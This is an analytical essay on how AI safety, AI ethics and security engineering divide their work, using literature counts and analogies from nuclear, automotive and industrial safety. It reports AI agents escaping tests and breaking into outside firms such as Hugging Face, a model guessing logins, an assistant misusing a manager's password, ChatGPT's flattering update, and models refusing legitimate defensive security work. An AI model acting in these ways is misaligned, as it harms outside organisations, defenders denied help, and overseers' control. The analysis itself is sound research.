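In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found that much published AI safety research has no direct connection with human extinction. This makes it harder to explain why safety researchers rarely write with people who study discrimination. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected 383 papers by searching two academic databases for work on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", then following references to add some influential work.

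The papers were sorted into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as when a classifier learns from mislabelled images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour. It included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk, along with research on agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction.

The review shows that people can do safety research without having any opinion about extinction. It is weaker evidence of what most people in the field care about, because the search term "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also finished their search in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all forum posts, where people worried about extinction often write.

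Silva and Oduro's later count points to the same gap in the evidence. Only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. These subjects are central to AI companies' policies and to much of the argument over AI safety, so conference papers must be a poor guide to what the people in that argument work on.

### A community that built itself

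In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the people academic databases tend to miss. They describe these people as an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Ahmed and colleagues examined four ways the community sustains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

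One account of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics begins with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group that reads books about superintelligence, and the group leads her to online forums. Discussions there persuade her to take a job building language models, and in the evenings she reads safety papers that other members have posted. Each step introduces her to more people who share her concerns, and she never has to meet anyone from AI ethics.

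Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to its causes through a fund linked to his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

No detailed reply from the community has turned up. When somebody shared the paper on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, the comments were about how hard the introduction was to read. But members' own descriptions of the community's growth agree with much of Ahmed and colleagues' account. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, says that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025. It attributes much of this growth to deliberate recruitment and training, and encourages readers to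 do more of both.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives researchers' reasons for working outside universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. University laboratories can't afford to train the largest models. Krueger said that until quite recently most academics had considered people worried about existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared the academics' suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

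The separation wasn't entirely the community's choice, because universities had kept these researchers at a distance, somewhat as Edinburgh's anatomists did with the phrenologists. Unlike the phrenologists, these researchers found rich supporters, and their ideas spread. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which makes the site's criticism of the community more credible.

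That criticism is mainly that mistakes can survive for longer when the same small circle of people funds, conducts and discusses research. Language researchers in universities complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie reports that none of the ten alignment papers in a pilot study cited an independent check of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Ten papers coded by one person can't establish a rate, but Navaie's calculation suggests that fewer than about 28% of alignment papers cite such a check.

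### Where security and safety engineering fit

We found no comparable count of the authors, citations or conferences that alignment research shares with security engineering or system safety engineering. This gap is serious because these groups are at the centre of the disputes over prompt injection, safety cases and the Hugging Face break-in.

The existing studies offer limited evidence about security. Roytburg and Miller included a conference on secure machine learning and treated AI security as a field related to safety, so their map can't show a border between the two. A quarter of Silva and Oduro's safety papers concern red teaming or resistance to attacks, so a lot of work on attacks appears at the same conferences as alignment research. But those papers may come from machine-learning researchers who began studying attacks rather than from people trained in security. Neither study included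 the main conferences on computer security or safety engineering, so neither could have found many of the people who work in those fields.

A better study would take papers from all three fields and count co-authorships and citations between fields separately. If security engineers often cited alignment papers but seldom wrote papers with alignment researchers, the groups would be specialised but not isolated. A count of co-authorships would miss, for example, that Bloomfield and Rushby know alignment researchers' safety cases well enough to criticise them in detail.

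There is some first-hand evidence, but it is thin. In an undated post on the blog of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, a security practitioner describes a first visit to an AI safety meetup in New York, where the other people were "speaking a language I don't understand, but wish I did". Some of the ideas were more familiar than the vocabulary, since a talk about comparing models with human performance kept reminding the writer of security testing.

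The writer thinks each side misses something. Security staff record what an agent did and whether it was allowed to, but have trouble explaining why. Safety researchers study that question, but those who neglect security build systems that are open to attack. The writer fears the same problem as in ordinary software development, where programmers and security staff never worked closely enough for programmers to find flaws early.

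This is one person's impression of one evening. Someone who chooses to attend such a meeting is probably friendlier than most, and Zenity benefits if developers think they need both kinds of expert. We found no similar account by an alignment researcher working among security engineers, so we have to rely on alignment researchers' published arguments for what they think security engineers fail to understand.

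### Hostility or specialisation?

Low rates of co-authorship don't by themselves show hostility, because they may reflect the different skills that safety and ethics research require. In Silva and Oduro's study, about 10% of ethics papers used data from human participants, compared with 1% of safety papers. The study also found that 38% of safety papers examined the inside of a model, compared with 2% of ethics papers.

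But some people in AI safety and AI ethics are hostile to each other. Critics in AI ethics argue that attention to extinction takes money and talent away from people AI is harming now, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have traced the AI safety movement's ideas to eugenics. On the other side, the physicist Max Tegmark said in 2023 that other issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct. Engineers also complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. Each side claims that the other's work is less important or less useful, which is a familiar kind of boundary-work.

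In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of dealing with such tensions. People can try to discredit the other side, refuse to engage with it, share conferences and committees while following separate agendas, or map their disagreements and work together where they can. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh favour the last. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They took the ethics papers from two ethics conferences and most of the safety papers from the websites of safety organisations and researchers, so some of the differences they found resulted from how they selected the papers. The overlaps are more convincing because they appeared despite that selection.

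Hostility and specialisation can also produce each other. Academics' suspicion of alignment research gave alignment researchers a reason to build their own forums and training programmes. A new student could spend years in these without disliking anyone in AI ethics or learning much about the field. The separation would continue even if all the original opponents reconciled.

Specialisation probably explains more of the distance between alignment researchers and security engineers than disagreement does. Horatau and Mowshowitz disagreed sharply about the Hugging Face break-in, but neither thought the other's subject was unimportant, and OpenAI needed both kinds of expertise to respond. The two groups mostly fit the third of the four arrangements, in which they share committees and company policies but do separate work. Separate funding, such as that from the National Science Foundation and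 DARPA, can deepen the division even when the groups have no quarrel.

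## Which problems are left without an owner?

When several groups divide up a field, some problems may be left without an owner, but anyone who wants more money for a subject can call it neglected. A stricter test has three conditions. First, somebody has documented a harm, or a hazard that could lead to one. Second, no group has people whose job is to deal with the problem and who must answer for it if they don't. Third, there is evidence that a remedy came late because the problem had no owner.

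A problem can be well known and still have no owner, because writing a paper about it doesn't satisfy anyone's duty to deal with it. The third condition excludes problems that remain unsolved only because they are hard. It also excludes cases where we can't tell whether there is an owner, such as jailbreak reports sent through a feedback form that may not reach anyone. Abbott expected professions to compete for any problem that nobody controlled, so a gap that lasts for years needs an explanation.

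| Candidate | Documented? | No owner? | Remedy delayed for that reason? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing, handover and misplaced trust | Yes | No, system safety engineers claim it | Probably, in some companies | Rejected |
| Dangers in development and internal testing | Yes | Yes, until summer 2026 | Probably, by several weeks | A gap |
| Gradual harm to users | Yes, for some harms | Mostly | Some evidence for emotional dependence, none for lost skills | A gap in part |
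| Safeguards that block defenders | Yes | No, AI developers own it | Not shown | Rejected |

### Staffing, handover and misplaced trust

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had done too little about a familiar problem: people tend to stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It had no safety division or safety manager. When it resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two people in each car again.

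This problem already had an owner, although the harm was real and the remedy came late. Accident investigators had studied the same lapse in pilots for decades. Dobbe, Habli and Mylius all treat staffing, approvals and the authority to stop a machine as ordinary parts of safety engineering. Uber needed to employ some safety engineers rather than wait for a new discipline.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, persuasion and costly errors in products. This is good evidence that AI developers neglect what happens after a product reaches its users. However, the sample leaves out York and Delft, where Habli and Dobbe work,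 so it is weak evidence that everyone neglects it.

Most organisations that use AI have no role for safety engineers. An airline has to make somebody responsible for safety, but a company that installs an AI office assistant usually doesn't have to. A manager or a regulator could change that without settling what "AI safety" means.

### Dangers before release

Models from Anthropic and Google also got out of tests in 2026, as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic's model broke into three outside organisations. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies, partly by guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise. One company's carelessness can't fully explain the same kind of accident at three leading developers.

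Researchers had described the danger before the Hugging Face break-in. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), published about fifteen months earlier, examines the use of advanced AI inside the companies that build it and concludes that governance of such use "appears absent". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three reasons why regulators might miss these dangers: a law may apply only once a company releases a model, an internal model may keep changing while the rules assume a fixed version, and outsiders can see very little of what happens inside the company.

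At OpenAI, security staff were responsible for protecting the servers and alignment researchers for studying how models behave, but the hacking test fell partly outside both groups' routines. OpenAI already used software to check the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the models taking this test.

The internal team that saw the message board in late May also noticed agents reaching the internet. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the board or appreciate what it meant. Their staff found that somebody had taken over the shared service with administrator powers, so they repaired a compromised server and let the tests resume. The repair happened to erase the message board. Somebody who studied models would have been more likely to ask why the agents kept trying to get out.

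OpenAI's new procedure for misbehaving models is largely about ownership, and the company would have had less reason to write it if responsibilities had been clear in May. This suggests that a missing owner caused the delay but doesn't prove it, because a busy team can fail to pass on a warning even if everyone knows whose job it is to act.

European regulators have had trouble with the same boundary. The European Commission told Soares that developers' duty to assess and reduce serious risks lasts from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in law and technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing, because the AI Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as placing something on the market. One of the strongest powers, making a company withdraw a model,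 achieves little against an unreleased research model that OpenAI has already deactivated.

Soares also says that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If OpenAI knew about the incident at the time, a prompt report might have alerted officials before the July break-in.

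The Commission is now trying to take responsibility for the problem. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that its decision on whether to investigate could slip to January. Stanciuc describes a possible way around the Act's research exemption, which is to treat the break-ins as evidence that the companies had assessed the risks of their internal work badly. Until the Commission or a court settles that point, the company that runs the test is the main owner of this problem.

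### Harm that builds up slowly

A chatbot can harm someone without giving an answer that looks dangerous. A lonely user may come to depend on it over several months, and a student who lets it write every essay may never learn to write one. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for research on such harms among about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Roughly 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten of those dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two of the ten were about addiction, and none was about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising.

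Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they probably missed some papers. But even if they found only one in five, the subject would account for about 50 papers out of 2,000. They also searched the technical documents for seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and found the subject similarly neglected.

There is some evidence of actual harm. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had become used to AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. Without the AI, these doctors found growths in about 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before it was introduced. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be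 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Attachment is not always harmful, though, and some of these people may have been lonely before they started using it.

Deskilling does not meet the test for a problem without an owner. Doctors ran the Polish study and published it for other doctors, so the medical profession has begun to treat the loss of medical skills as its own problem. Teachers could do the same for the loss of writing skills. Nobody has shown that putting an AI safety team in charge would have produced a remedy sooner.

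Emotional dependence on chatbots comes closer to being a problem without an owner. Psychologists and psychiatrists treat people in distress, but they can't change the chatbots or see most of the conversations. AI companies can do both. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that it had no specific test for flattery and its existing measures had looked good. In October it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

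Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect, though they admit these reasons rest heavily on their own perceptions. Regulators already require companies to deal with some other harms. Companies have commercial reasons to make products that people trust and enjoy. Slow harms are hard to identify, and researchers prefer problems where they can make quick progress. University researchers tend to follow the industry's lead.

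The best technical explanation for why no group competed for this problem seems to be that dependence is hard to identify. A tester can recognise an abusive reply at once, but has to follow one person through many conversations to recognise dependence. Commercial interest probably matters too. Chalkidis and Søgaard want chatbots to encourage people to use them less, and they see no obvious financial reason for a company to build one that does. An expert group that claimed the problem would have to persuade its employer to accept a less popular product.

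### Safeguards that block defenders

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models. This meant giving the models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. Hugging Face says this let them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

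Other people soon used the incident to argue about policy. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, as saying the safeguards had "impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. He had a commercial reason to make this point, since his company is built around open models. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, where it stated that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

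*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) had measured the problem before the attack, using 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models refused or evaded 12.2% of all the requests and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer before somebody uses them.

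The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of authorisation from the same requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the wording itself apparently mattered. Part of the original difference could also have come from students mentioning authorisation when their requests were more alarming. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

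There is some reason to doubt a user who claims to have permission, because an attacker can make the same claim, so an alignment researcher might defend a refusal that a security engineer finds absurd. One way to resolve this is to check who the user is before the conversation begins. OpenAI does this through a programme for approved defenders, which Hugging Face joined only after the attack. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* page warns that members will still meet some refusals. It also lists malware analysis among the riskier tasks that may need a more specialised model, so membership alone might not have solved Hugging Face's problem.

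That programme is one reason to reject this candidate. Another is that at least one set of cybersecurity tests already measured how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests. So developers knew about the problem and had started work on it, though they had not made enough progress to help Hugging Face in time. There is also no evidence that the refusals delayed a remedy for long, since the staff found another model and finished quickly. Running that model themselves also kept stolen passwords inside the company.

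A small firm without powerful computers or staff who could set up an open model might have lost days. Evidence of such a case would strengthen the complaint about delay, but the problem would still have an owner. The developer gets the blame if its model helps a criminal, while the defender suffers most of the harm when the model refuses to help. Developers would have more reason to correct this imbalance if they had to publish how often their models help criminals and how often they refuse defenders.

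### How other industries joined safety and security

In *Securing the Frontier*, Stifel wants people preparing for advanced AI to draw on decades of cybersecurity experience and be honest about what has and hasn't worked. Some of the most relevant experience comes from industries where an attack can injure people as well as steal data.

A locked door in a nuclear power station slows down firefighters as well as saboteurs. Qi and colleagues describe how safety and security specialists developed separate rules for such places. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements now call for safety and security measures that do not compromise one another. Since 2009, American regulators have had a similar rule, which requires operators to assess in advance whether a change to a plant's equipment could harm security, or whether a change to its security arrangements could harm safety.

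This arrangement lets both groups keep their own experts and gives each a chance to object. It takes more time, because somebody has to review changes that would otherwise need only one approval. It also creates a problem with secrecy, because safety engineers learn by sharing mistakes with other plants, while security staff try to hide weaknesses from people who might exploit them. Attacks on reactors are so rare that nobody can say how many the arrangement has prevented.

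A similar check might have helped OpenAI in early July, when security staff rebuilt the shared service and the tests resumed. The staff would have had to ask someone who understood the models whether it was safe to restart. But a nuclear plant changes slowly and needs a licence to operate, while an AI developer may change its models and tools several times a day. The developer could therefore review only the more serious changes, and someone would have to decide in advance which changes counted as serious.

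From 2011, carmakers had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, which dealt with faults such as a failed sensor. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could interfere with a Jeep over the internet while somebody was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 required companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity staff. A separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, followed in 2021.

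The two standards share a scale for rating injuries. Security engineers consider four kinds of damage from an attack (to safety, money, the working of the car and privacy), and they take the safety ratings from ISO 26262. The scale is a practical boundary object because a safety engineer studying brake failure and a security engineer studying an attack that disables the brakes can both use it to rate the resulting injuries, even though they estimate the likelihood of each event quite differently.

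Carmakers have had to pay for a second analysis and keep it up to date. European rules based on a United Nations regulation made cybersecurity a condition of selling new cars, and by July 2024 the rules also covered existing models. Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU because updating the old design to comply wasn't worthwhile.

Neither standard properly covered accidents in which every part works as designed and nobody has attacked the system. For example, a driver-assistance camera may mistake a white lorry for bright sky. The industry needed another standard, ISO 21448, for these dangers, and published the full version in 2022. The AI assistant that used a manager's password to approve invoices is a similar case, because no part was broken and nobody attacked it. An AI company that joined its safety and security teams could still miss such cases if one team looked only for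 faults and the other only for attacks.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't rate every possible injury in advance, for the reason Khlaaf gave, whereas a carmaker at least knows that its cars will be driven on roads.

In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, which shut down dangerous processes when something goes wrong. Safety engineers had designed the controllers to cope with random faults, but the attackers tried to reprogram them. A mistake in the attack apparently triggered a safe shutdown in August, which led investigators to the malware. By most accounts, people at the plant had mistaken an earlier shutdown in June for an ordinary mechanical problem. Much like OpenAI's security staff in July, they stopped looking once they had found an explanation from their own field.

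The industry's main standard for such controllers had required a security risk assessment since 2016, so a written requirement was not enough. In 2019 the International Electrotechnical Commission published guidance, IEC TR 63069, on making safety and security work compatible. Under the guidance, security measures should protect the safety functions, and neither should interfere with the other. This gave engineers a common procedure but couldn't remove the conflict over updates. Security engineers want to fix known flaws quickly, but safety engineers want to test any change to a controller before relying on it, and some plants stop for maintenance only once every few years.

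The closest equivalent in an AI company is the software that monitors a model and can stop it. Triton suggests that developers should expect capable agents to attack the monitor itself. But the comparison is weaker when the safeguard is the model's own training. A plant can keep its safety controller apart from the machinery and use a physical key to prevent reprogramming, although at the Saudi plant somebody had left the key in the position that allowed it. A model's refusals are stored in the same weights as its abilities, so there is no separate part to lock. Some systems are also safer to shut down than others. An AI company can stop a test at little risk to anyone, but a hospital that suddenly switched off its scheduling assistant might harm patients.

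### The case for keeping the groups apart

None of these industries merged its safety and security engineers into a single profession, and there are good reasons not to try it with AI. Qi and colleagues point out that security specialists need to be good at thinking like an adversary, while safety work often requires understanding the people and institutions a system affects. A few people can do both well, but a programme that tried to train everyone in both would probably produce many who did neither well.

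Separate groups can also check each other. After the break-in, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, whereas a single team that had designed the test, the isolation and the training would have had to criticise all of its own work. This check is weaker if both groups report to the same executive, who can overrule them both, but two groups with separate managers and budgets are still harder to silence than one.

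A merger might also spread one group's blind spots, because the larger or better-funded group tends to decide what counts as good work. Security engineers in charge of the combined department might treat the next escape as another compromised server, while alignment researchers might spend months on the model's motives and leave the server open. In Abbott's terms, the merger would be a takeover, and the department could stop asking the defeated group's questions.

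When the groups are separate, somebody has to pass information between them, and a person in each group may assume that somebody in the other has done it. The American nuclear rule addresses this with little extra effort by making one organisation responsible for checking how the two kinds of work affect each other. An AI company could do the same by appointing someone who sees both groups' reports, can stop a test, and must explain in writing any decision to let it continue.

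Merging safety and security would also do little about chatbot dependence, one of the two gaps that passed the test. People who become dependent need help from psychologists, who belong to neither group, and from someone in the company with the authority to make the product less absorbing. For dangers before release, a merger might have brought the warning from May to the right people sooner, but it would not have settled whether the European Commission had authority over the experiment.
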